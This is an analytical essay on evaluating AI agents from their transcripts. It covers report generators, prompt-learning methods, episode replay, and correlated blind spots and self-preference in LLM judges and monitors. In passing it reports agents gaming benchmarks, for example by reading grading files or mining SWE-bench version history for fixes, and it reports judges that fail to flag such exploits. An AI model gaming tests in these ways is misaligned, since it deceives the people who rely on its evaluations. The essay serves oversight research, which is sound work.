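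There is good evidence that one report was more useful to engineers, but none that its findings were more accurate. Manglik and colleagues conclude that downstream results should decide which report is better. That is reasonable if the goal is to improve the agent, but anyone who wants to know why it fails still has to check the findings.

### A coding agent with no report

An automated version of the experiment provides the missing comparison by measuring improvement without a report. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, rewrites the scaffold. The revised agent then attempts a set of training tasks, the analysis system writes a new report on those runs, and the cycle repeats until the score on a separate validation set stops improving. In one comparison condition, Claude Code receives only the scaffold's code, and in another it receives the raw transcripts without a report.

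The table shows scores on held-out tasks. "Chosen round" is the round with the best validation score, which is the version a developer would keep. "Best round" is the highest test score in any round, which a developer could not know in advance. RLM is a recursive language model, which calls itself on parts of the data.

| Information given to the coding agent | SpreadsheetBench, trial 1 (chosen round) | SpreadsheetBench, trial 2 (chosen round) | APEX-Agents, chosen round | APEX-Agents, best round |
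|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator reports | 80% | 88% | 28 of 144 | 42 of 144 |
| CC Subagents reports | 76% | 82% | 23 | 32 |
| RLM reports | 79% | 82% | 30 | 32 |
| Raw transcripts, no report | not run | 83% | 39 | 39 |
| Scaffold code only | 80% | 76% | 35 | 35 |
| Unmodified agent | 41–44% | not run | 30.8 | 30.8 |

On SpreadsheetBench, the coding agent with only the code raised the score from about 42% to 78%, averaged over the two trials. With Insights Generator reports, it reached 84%. A capable model could therefore make most of the improvement without seeing the agent run. The engineers, who also had Claude Code or a similar assistant, would probably have gained a good deal without a report.

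One of the reports shows why scores on the benchmark were so easy to improve. After the first round, Insights Generator attributed 84% of the failures to the agent writing formulas into cells with a Python library that stores them as text and never calculates them. The coding agent reached 80% in its first round using the code alone, so it must have prevented many of those failures.

Once the obvious faults were fixed, the code alone was a poor guide. In the second round of the first trial, the coding agent added an instruction to write a best estimate whenever the right value was uncertain, but some cells in SpreadsheetBench should stay blank. The score dropped from 80% to 58%, and 12 of the 13 newly failed tasks had an entry in a cell that should have been blank. On APEX-Agents, a coding agent with Insights Generator reports made a similar mistake when it added a planning step, which led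 the agent it was editing to submit plans instead of answers. Insights Generator identified the problem in its next report, and the coding agent removed the step.

Transcripts clearly help a developer notice that a change has backfired, but it is less clear that the developer needs a report to do so. In the second SpreadsheetBench trial, the coding agent scored 83% with raw transcripts and 88% with Insights Generator reports, a difference of about five tasks.

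The largest gain in the table, to 42 tasks solved on APEX-Agents, should be read with the most caution. The loop with Insights Generator ran for seven rounds, compared with four for each of the rival reports, so it had more chances to produce a high best score. The unmodified agent's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.59 tasks, so the best of seven runs would average about 34 with no improvement. The score of 42 is well above that, but it comes from one trial and is not significant after the researchers' correction for the number of systems compared. In the round that validation would have selected, the agent solved 28 tasks, fewer than the unmodified one. Validation scores predicted test scores poorly on this benchmark for every system.

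Budget also mattered. The runs that produced the score of 42 spent about $174 per round on analysis. When the researchers capped spending at $10, $25 or $50 per round, the best scores for all three systems were between 27 and 35 tasks, and none was clearly better than the unmodified agent's. At $10 and $25, Insights Generator ran out of money before it started any Investigators, so its reports contained only unchecked proposals. The best scores from those reports were 33 and 34, and the best score from the $50 reports, which included some investigation, was also 34.

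On the two easier collections, a report from Insights Generator cost $44 on average and took 48 minutes, compared with $38 for CC Subagents and $8 for RLM. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash cut the cost of an APEX-Agents report from $174 to $19. Its best round reached 34 tasks.

### What the judges rewarded

Manglik and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 compare the reports directly. It read two reports at a time, in both orders, and chose the one it judged more useful for fixing the agent. Insights Generator won 76% of its comparisons on SpreadsheetBench and Humanity's Last Exam, ahead of CC Subagents with 61%.

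Claude Opus 4.6 had both written and judged the reports, so the researchers repeated the judging with GPT-5.4. Insights Generator came first again on all three benchmarks, and the rank correlations between the two judges were 0.99, 0.95 and 0.77. Any preference Claude has for its own style is therefore unlikely to explain the result, and the rival systems also ran on Claude. Insights Generator's lead was less secure when the judges scored reports against a fixed rubric. On the two easier benchmarks, GPT-5.4 gave the highest marks to a system modelled on Trace2Skill, a method for writing instructions from transcripts.

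Two judges can agree and still prefer reports with unsupported findings. Separately, a model read up to three of the transcripts cited for each finding and decided whether they supported it. Across all the systems, it judged about 82% of findings on the two easier benchmarks to be fully supported. The researchers then deleted the unsupported findings from Insights Generator's APEX-Agents reports and had the judges compare the reports again. The shortened report won less often at every budget. With a $25 budget, removing two of nine findings cut the win rate from 42.5% to 20%. When the judges compared the two versions directly, they preferred the one with the unsupported findings in 13 of 16 comparisons.

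A version of Insights Generator without the tool that extracts features from each transcript shows the same weakness. Both judges scored its APEX-Agents report higher on the rubric than the full system's, although 18% of its findings cited transcripts that did not exist. When the coding agent used this version's $50-budget reports, the modified agent solved only 19 tasks in its best round, compared with 30.8 for the unmodified agent. This was a single trial, but the drop is too large to be ordinary variation.

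Checks against the data are more reassuring about the full system. All 951 transcripts cited in the reports on the two easier benchmarks exist, and every frequency that the researchers could recompute from recorded outcomes was correct. But only 62% of the quotations on SpreadsheetBench and 41% on Humanity's Last Exam matched the transcript word for word, although the system was instructed to quote verbatim. The rest may be fair paraphrases, but a program can't confirm that.

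### Agents that learn from their own attempts

An agent can also use a description as part of its own instructions. Several methods have an agent attempt some tasks, use a language model to describe what distinguished good attempts from bad ones, and add that description to the agent's prompt. The agent's weights stay the same, so any change in performance on new tasks comes from the prompt.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe an early version in *ExpeL*. When the agent fails a training task, it retries with its own reflections on what went wrong added to the prompt. GPT-4 then reads either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or a set of successes from different tasks, and edits a running list of insights. It can add an insight, reword one, or vote one up or down. A new insight starts with a count of two, and the system deletes it if the count falls to zero.

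The votes are much weaker validation than a count. An upvote means that a model found the insight relevant to one pair of attempts, and nobody checks how many other successes and failures it fits. The attempts in a pair are also not fully comparable, because the successful one often had reflections that the failed one lacked. Zhao and colleagues report better results than existing methods in three domains, but their agent also received examples of its past successes on similar tasks, so the overall gain doesn't measure the effect of the insights alone.

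Cai, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, start from a common method of reinforcement learning. In the ordinary method, a model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt i receives an advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the attempt's reward. If two of five attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less so. If all five have the same outcome, there is nothing to learn from the comparison.

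The training-free version replaces this number with a sentence. Only for problems with both successful and failed attempts, a language model summarises each attempt, explains why some succeeded and others failed, and extracts a short piece of advice. The advice goes into a library, which the model can extend, reword or prune, and the library goes into the prompt for the next round. Every comparison is between attempts at the same problem, so a problem's difficulty can't produce a false difference, as in the within-task validity score.

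The researchers used 100 mathematics problems, with five attempts per problem in each of three rounds, and then tested the agent on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The scores are averages over 32 runs per problem by DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which could run code.

| Advice in the agent's prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| Written by the model without any attempts | 79.8% | 67.3% |
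| From one attempt per problem | 80.4% | 69.3% |
| From five attempts, without the correct answers | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| From five attempts, with the correct answers | 82.7% | 73.3% |

The Diplomacy prompt experiment lacked these controls. Advice that the model wrote from general knowledge had no effect, so the gain did not come merely from having a list of tips in the prompt. Advice from single attempts helped only slightly. The model needed to see several attempts at the same problem and to know which were right.

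The gains are modest. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so 5.4 percentage points is about one and a half more problems. On WebWalkerQA, a test of web searching, the same method raised the score from 63.2% to 67.8%. The controls for web searching used only 51 questions, and the full method answered one more than the agent without advice. With a weaker model, QwQ-32B, it answered one fewer. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit, which may be true, but a difference of one question is very weak evidence for it.

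*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of successful and failed runs to produce a skill, a folder of written instructions for a type of task. Separate analysts each read one transcript and propose an edit to the skill, so no analyst directly compares a success with a failure. The analyst of a successful run just looks for good habits, while the analyst of a failed run can open the files, compare the output with the correct answer and try out a fix. The system discards failures whose cause it can't establish. A model then merges the edits in stages, favouring those that recur across transcripts.

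Trying out a fix is itself a small intervention, made before the agent's instructions change. Ni and colleagues compared an analyst that could do this with one that only reads the log and proposes an edit in a single call. The analyst that could test fixes led to better skills in most settings.

On 200 held-out spreadsheet tasks, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 48.3% of the time with a skill written by Anthropic. Editing the skill raised this to 65.8% when the edits came only from failures, 66.3% when they came only from successes, and 69.8% when they came from both. So the successes contained lessons that the failures did not, and the practice of reading only failures would miss them.

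Some changes lowered scores on other tasks or with other models. The version based only on successes lowered the same model's score on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables, by 10 points. Anthropic's original skill cut the smaller Qwen3.5-35B's score on the spreadsheet tasks from 19.0% to 9.7%. The paper's most striking figure is a gain of 57.65 points for the larger model on WikiTableQuestions, measured from the 23.7% it scored with a weak skill that a model had drafted from general knowledge. Anthropic's skill already reached 74.7% on the same questions, so most of that gain did not depend on lessons from the transcripts.

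An edit can recur across transcripts without distinguishing successful episodes from failed ones. It might still help, because telling an agent to do something every time is different from observing that it sometimes does.

The individual edits also interact. Ni and colleagues added edits one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most on a validation set. The score rose for a few steps, then levelled off below the score for all the edits together. Some edits fixed the tasks they targeted but broke others, and many repeated advice that was already there. Testing hypotheses one at a time can therefore give the wrong idea of their combined effect, while testing them all together, as in the test of ten behaviours in Diplomacy, doesn't show which ones matter.

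A factorial experiment avoids much of this trade-off. With ten instructions and 200 runs, each instruction would appear in a random half of the runs, independently of the others. The comparison for each instruction would then use all 200 runs, about 100 with it and 100 without it, and average over many combinations of the other instructions.

### Replaying one episode

A new instruction affects every step of every episode, so a higher score doesn't show where the instruction helped. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a much narrower change. It restores a failed episode to its state just before a suspected error, edits one message and lets the agent continue from there.

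They turned to this method after finding that written records often don't show which step was at fault. They reviewed 29 failed episodes from the Who&When collection and considered the official answer uncertain in 14. GPT-5 named the official step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Some episodes contained several separate plans, each with its own mistake, and more than one edit could make the same episode succeed.

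DoVer splits an episode wherever the agent makes a new plan. For each part, GPT-4o names a suspected error and writes a correction to the plan or to an instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent. The system then replays the episode three times from the point of the correction. The hypothesis about the error counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents followed the correction in at least two runs but made little or no progress. If the agents did not carry out the correction, the result is usually inconclusive.

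| Source of failed episodes | Edited parts | Replays that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

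One refuted hypothesis was that the web-browsing agent had not found a data file. When the correction told the agent to open the file, which it had already done, it opened the file again and the episode still failed. Without this test, a reader might well have believed the explanation.

The main results don't include replays from the same point with no edit, so the success rates are difficult to interpret. If an agent solves a task with probability p from that point without help, the chance that at least two of three replays succeed is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.3, about 22% of worthless corrections would therefore count as validated. The problem is probably worst for GSMPlus, where the agents had failed only 214 of 2,400 problems, and many of those failures may have been slips.

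Ma and colleagues compare DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer and try to improve it, using the 26 failed episodes in the second row. Neither method rescued any of them. This suggests that a correction made at the end comes too late, but because both methods start there, the comparison doesn't show what a fresh attempt from the middle would achieve.

A correction can also add help beyond what is needed to test the hypothesis. If GPT-4o writes a better search query into the message, a success may be due to the query rather than to fixing the supposed error. A failed replay is also ambiguous, because the diagnosis may be right but the remedy poor, or the episode may contain another mistake. In more than half of the cases in the first two rows, the agents could not or did not carry out the correction. In one case, the browsing agent could not jump to the bottom of a page. After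 the researchers added a tool for this and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of the previously inconclusive episodes.

Comparing an edited replay with an unedited control can show where a change helps, which changing the prompt can't. Both versions share everything before the edit, including the task, the earlier mistakes and what the agent has already seen. If the edited version succeeds much more often, the edit made the difference at that step in that episode. A new prompt may change what the agent does from its first action, so the instruction could be helping at a point nobody had in mind.

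Replaying one episode doesn't show whether the same edit would matter in others. To test a claim about hundreds of episodes, an experimenter would have to make the same kind of edit in a random sample of them. The experimenter should also try both to fix failed episodes and to break successful ones. DoVer doesn't attempt the second because it starts only from failures. In episode B of the sales database example, the experimenter would insert a lookup of the region codes before the agent filters by "North", then replay the rest many times with and without it. In episode A, the experimenter would remove the lookup and its result. If B then usually succeeds with the lookup and A usually fails without it, and the same happens in most other episodes, the lookup is a cause of success rather than just something common in successful runs.

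## Blind spots shared by the analysing model and the agent

An experiment can only test hypotheses that have been proposed, usually by a language model. Nobody would replay episode B with a lookup of the region codes, for example, without first noticing that the lookup was missing. If the model overlooks the same things as the agent, the true explanation may never be tested.

Language models learn from much the same text by similar methods, so they tend to make similar mistakes. When an agent fails because of a mistaken assumption, its transcript looks sound to a reader with the same assumption. In episode B, the agent assumes that the database contains the word "North", gets a total of 0 and reports that the task is complete. A reader who also expects "North" sees a correct query and a region without orders. If the proposer finds nothing odd in that query either, it will look for the cause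 elsewhere and leave the true difference off its list of hypotheses. This is a shared blind spot, and the validator can't correct it because it only checks hypotheses on the list.

Its size depends on how strongly the two models' oversights are correlated. If the agent and the analysing model each miss a share p of the cues that matter, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

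p² + ρ p(1 − p)

For p = 20%, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Cues that both miss | Share of the agent's missed cues that the analysing model also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 100% |

The last column matters most because the agent's failures come from cues it missed. A model that misses 20% of randomly chosen cues appears accurate in a test. But if its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's, it would still miss 60% of the cues that explain the agent's failures.

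The second step is weaker when a model compares successes with failures. Unlike the agent in episode B, the analysing model has a record that the episode failed, and it can also read episode A, where the agent found the codes N, S, E and W. It can therefore find that successful runs looked up the codes, even if it would also have assumed that "North" was valid. The argument is stronger if the agent makes the same assumption in every run, because then no successful run shows the alternative. It is strongest if a language model also grades the episodes. A grader that treats "North" as correct could mark episode B as a success, and the comparison would then use wrong labels.

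### How similar the mistakes are

The first step has the most evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42% compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

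Two models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a misconception, because one wrong option may be more plausible than the others. If the answer key is wrong, every good model will choose the same correct answer and be marked wrong, which would also make accurate models look more alike than they are.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy:

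κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models give the same answer, taking into account the probability that each assigns to every option. c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two independent models that each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 52% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

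Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

They also tested whether similarity affects judgement. Nine models judged 39 models' written answers to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, without seeing the correct answers. Scores rose with the judge's similarity to the model it was judging, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, because good models tend to resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice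 versions of the questions and Llama had scored 51%.

This supports the second step of the argument, since a judge that would make the same mistake is unlikely to mark it wrong. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one model's answers to grade others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider. But similarity and leniency could have a common cause, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that testing for causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

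More recent models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. This means that when one model was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors had been independent. Five small open-weight models were less accurate, at 66%, but their errors were also less correlated, at 0.20.

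With so few errors, faulty reference answers could account for much of the 0.56 correlation. If 4.5% of the reference answers were wrong, judges this accurate would show a correlation of about 0.5 even if their errors were otherwise independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the answers made little difference for their open-weight judges, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. Choosing between two responses is also very different from spotting a missing lookup in a 50,000-token transcript. The correlation between an agent and the model that analyses it could be higher or lower than 0.56.

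### Judges and their own model family

Self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own outputs or those of related models too highly, is another reason to distrust a model's reading of its own family. Recent studies have found it in judgements of agents. In *INFUSE* (2026), three judges checked 2,996 agent transcripts for signs that hidden instructions had hijacked the agent. Compared with the other two judges, GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards GPT agents than towards the rest. In *GAUGE* (2026), which used a 7-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher scores than GPT-5.5 did. The gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for others, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed. All four judges in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) favoured complaint-handling agents from their own family most, although the effect was weakest for GPT-5.

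A judge may also favour its own family because those agents are better at what it values. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in style and quality by having ten models judge selections from a shared list of story constraints, which gave them no prose style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know which model had made the selection. Judges scored a selection higher when a label attributed it to them and lower when a label named another model, whether or not the label was true.

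Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. Models rated code and tool use more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier work than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself, unlike in the study by Chae and colleagues. When models rated their own code in a new conversation, their scores separated working from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when they rated it in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 in the same response.

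The loss came mainly from higher ratings for faulty code. A validator with this bias would miss more problems in failed episodes than in successful ones. Presenting transcripts in a new conversation, as material from a user and without naming the agent's model, is therefore a sensible way to reduce favouritism. Even a fair judge, however, can fail to notice a missing lookup.

### The exploit that looked routine

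The Hodoscope paper gives an example of a judge missing an exploit. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the commands that iQuest-Coder-V1 had used to find fixes in SWE-bench's version history, and asked whether anything was suspicious. The judge called it "a routine investigation step", but flagged the same command after the researchers described the known exploit.

This shows that the judge had a blind spot, but not that it shared one with the agent. The two models came from different developers, and the agent had used the version history rather than overlooked it. The judge also saw only one command, and honest programmers often read version histories. The researchers did not report whether the informed judge would also have flagged an innocent use of the same command, so it is unclear whether the judge had learned to recognise cheating or would flag every such command after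 a warning.

VibeCheck's GPT-4o proposer missed two weaknesses of GPT-3.5. This is closer to a blind spot shared by the two models, though a proposer from another model family might have missed them too.

### What the transcript leaves out

Sometimes the analysing model misses a cue because it is not in the transcript, in which case a better or less similar model cannot find it either. *trajectory-judge* demonstrates this with an artificial customer-support desk, where the researcher inserted faults into correct runs. Some faults, such as refunding an order without checking that it was eligible, left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34 to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, because its input was identical. When the model was given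 every step and told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

A complete transcript records the command that starts a helper program, but not necessarily which files the program opens or which computers it contacts. If a script looks up the region codes internally, the transcript may show only the script's name, and the validator will mark the lookup as absent.

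In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) address this blind spot by recording activity at the operating-system level. They run the agent in an isolated environment and log the system calls and network traffic of every program the agent starts. They tested three models on 77 tasks, with three runs per task. Among the tasks where all three runs passed, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the benchmark's grading files in 7%.

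These figures do not measure how much a reader of the transcripts would have missed, because an agent that opens a grading file with an ordinary command also leaves a trace in the transcript. A system log shows that a program opened a file but not why, so logs and transcripts are most useful together.

The reasoning in a transcript is also incomplete, because an agent does not write down everything that influences an action. The reason it gives may not be the real cause, and some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, or none at all. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, points out that a transcript can show whether the reasoning fits the answer, but finding out whether it produced the answer takes a controlled experiment. A validator can check "the agent looked up the codes" against the commands, but adding "because it doubted the name" therefore makes the hypothesis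 riskier.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

A majority vote by several models on a hypothesis reduces errors that vary from one reading to the next, but it does not remove an error that all the models make. Varying errors are common. When GPT-4o-mini scored 388 of the transcripts in *INFUSE* a second time, it changed its verdict in 10% of cases.

The number of independent votes that a panel is worth can be estimated from the average correlation ρ between its judges' errors:

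n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) applied this calculation to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 1/0.39 = 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

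All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and that verdict was right on 290 (91%). Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same pair, but these nine were on 29. A verdict counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. Some of the 29 may therefore be defensible readings rather than mistakes, but the judges' agreement can't be used to tell which.

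Treating the judges' votes as separate observations also exaggerates statistical significance. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one set of responses appeared significantly better only when every vote was counted as independent. If three validators each read the same 200 episodes, the sample size is 200, not 600.

A judge's agreement with people can also mislead. *Catching One in Five* points out that studies that test whether a judge ranks responses as people do don't show what the judge misses. A judge could rank ten agents correctly while overlooking the same kind of defect in all of them.

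### Remedies and their limits

Using an analysing model from a different family than the agent's may not reduce their shared blind spots. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was much lower, at 0.07.

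A majority vote of the three best judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven, so adding weaker models did not improve the vote. But proposing hypotheses doesn't require a majority. An analyst can pool the suggestions of all the models and remove the false ones with a careful count, so a weak model is useful if it proposes one correct hypothesis that the strong models missed. Testing the extra hypotheses does require a stricter statistical correction.

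A different model also has to read well enough to notice the agent's errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares six arrangements in which one model reviewed another's work. The reviewers found 35 to 58% of factual errors, but only 9 to 31% of errors that depended on the operational context. An agent's wrong assumption about a particular database is probably closer to the second kind.

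Some comparisons need no language model. A program can count every command in the successful and failed runs and list the largest differences. For example, the database command SELECT DISTINCT lists the different values in a column. If it appears in 80 of 100 successes and 30 of 100 failures, it will be near the top of the list, whatever anyone expects the region names to be. Someone still has to choose what to count and work out why the difference matters. Sparse-autoencoder features cover far more than keywords, but they come from one model's internal activity and another model usually names them, so a blind spot can return at either stage.

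Hodoscope's density comparison can also draw attention to an action that no model recognises as a problem. But its summaries are deliberately generic, and might describe a search for "North" and a search for "N" with the same phrase, "filtered a table by a column value". If so, the comparison could not detect the difference that mattered.

People's mistakes are less alike than models' mistakes. On the sentence pairs, Kohli estimates that the human annotators are worth 5.8 independent votes and the models 2.2, although the comparison favours people because the correct answers also came from human annotators. A programmer who reads agent transcripts may also expect "North", and can read only a small share of them. If a cause accounts for 10% of failures, a random sample of 30 failed transcripts has a 96% chance of containing at least one case, but the reader still has to notice it. At least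 part of the sample should be random, because transcripts that a model has flagged will rarely contain what that model overlooks.

Tasks with known cues can be used to measure what an analysing model misses. The model in *trajectory-judge* that caught every skipped check was very poor at spotting false promises added to the final reply. Of the four invented sentences used for these promises, it flagged one every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases. A majority vote over three readings by the same model did not help. These results come from a small model and an artificial task, so the rates will not carry over to current analysing models, but they show that a model can seem thorough on one kind of fault and miss another almost completely.

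Researchers could also use known cues to test directly whether a blind spot is shared. They would take an agent from each of two model families, find cues that each agent overlooks, and confirm by experiment that pointing out those cues raises its success rate. An analysing model from each family would then read transcripts from both agents. Suppose each model misses 50% of the cues that its own family's agent overlooked and 30% of those that the other agent overlooked. The extra 20 percentage points would be evidence of a shared blind spot, because neither the models' reading ability nor the difficulty of the cues would explain a gap that appears in both directions. The test would cover only cues that someone had thought of, so it would leave out any that every model and every researcher overlooks.
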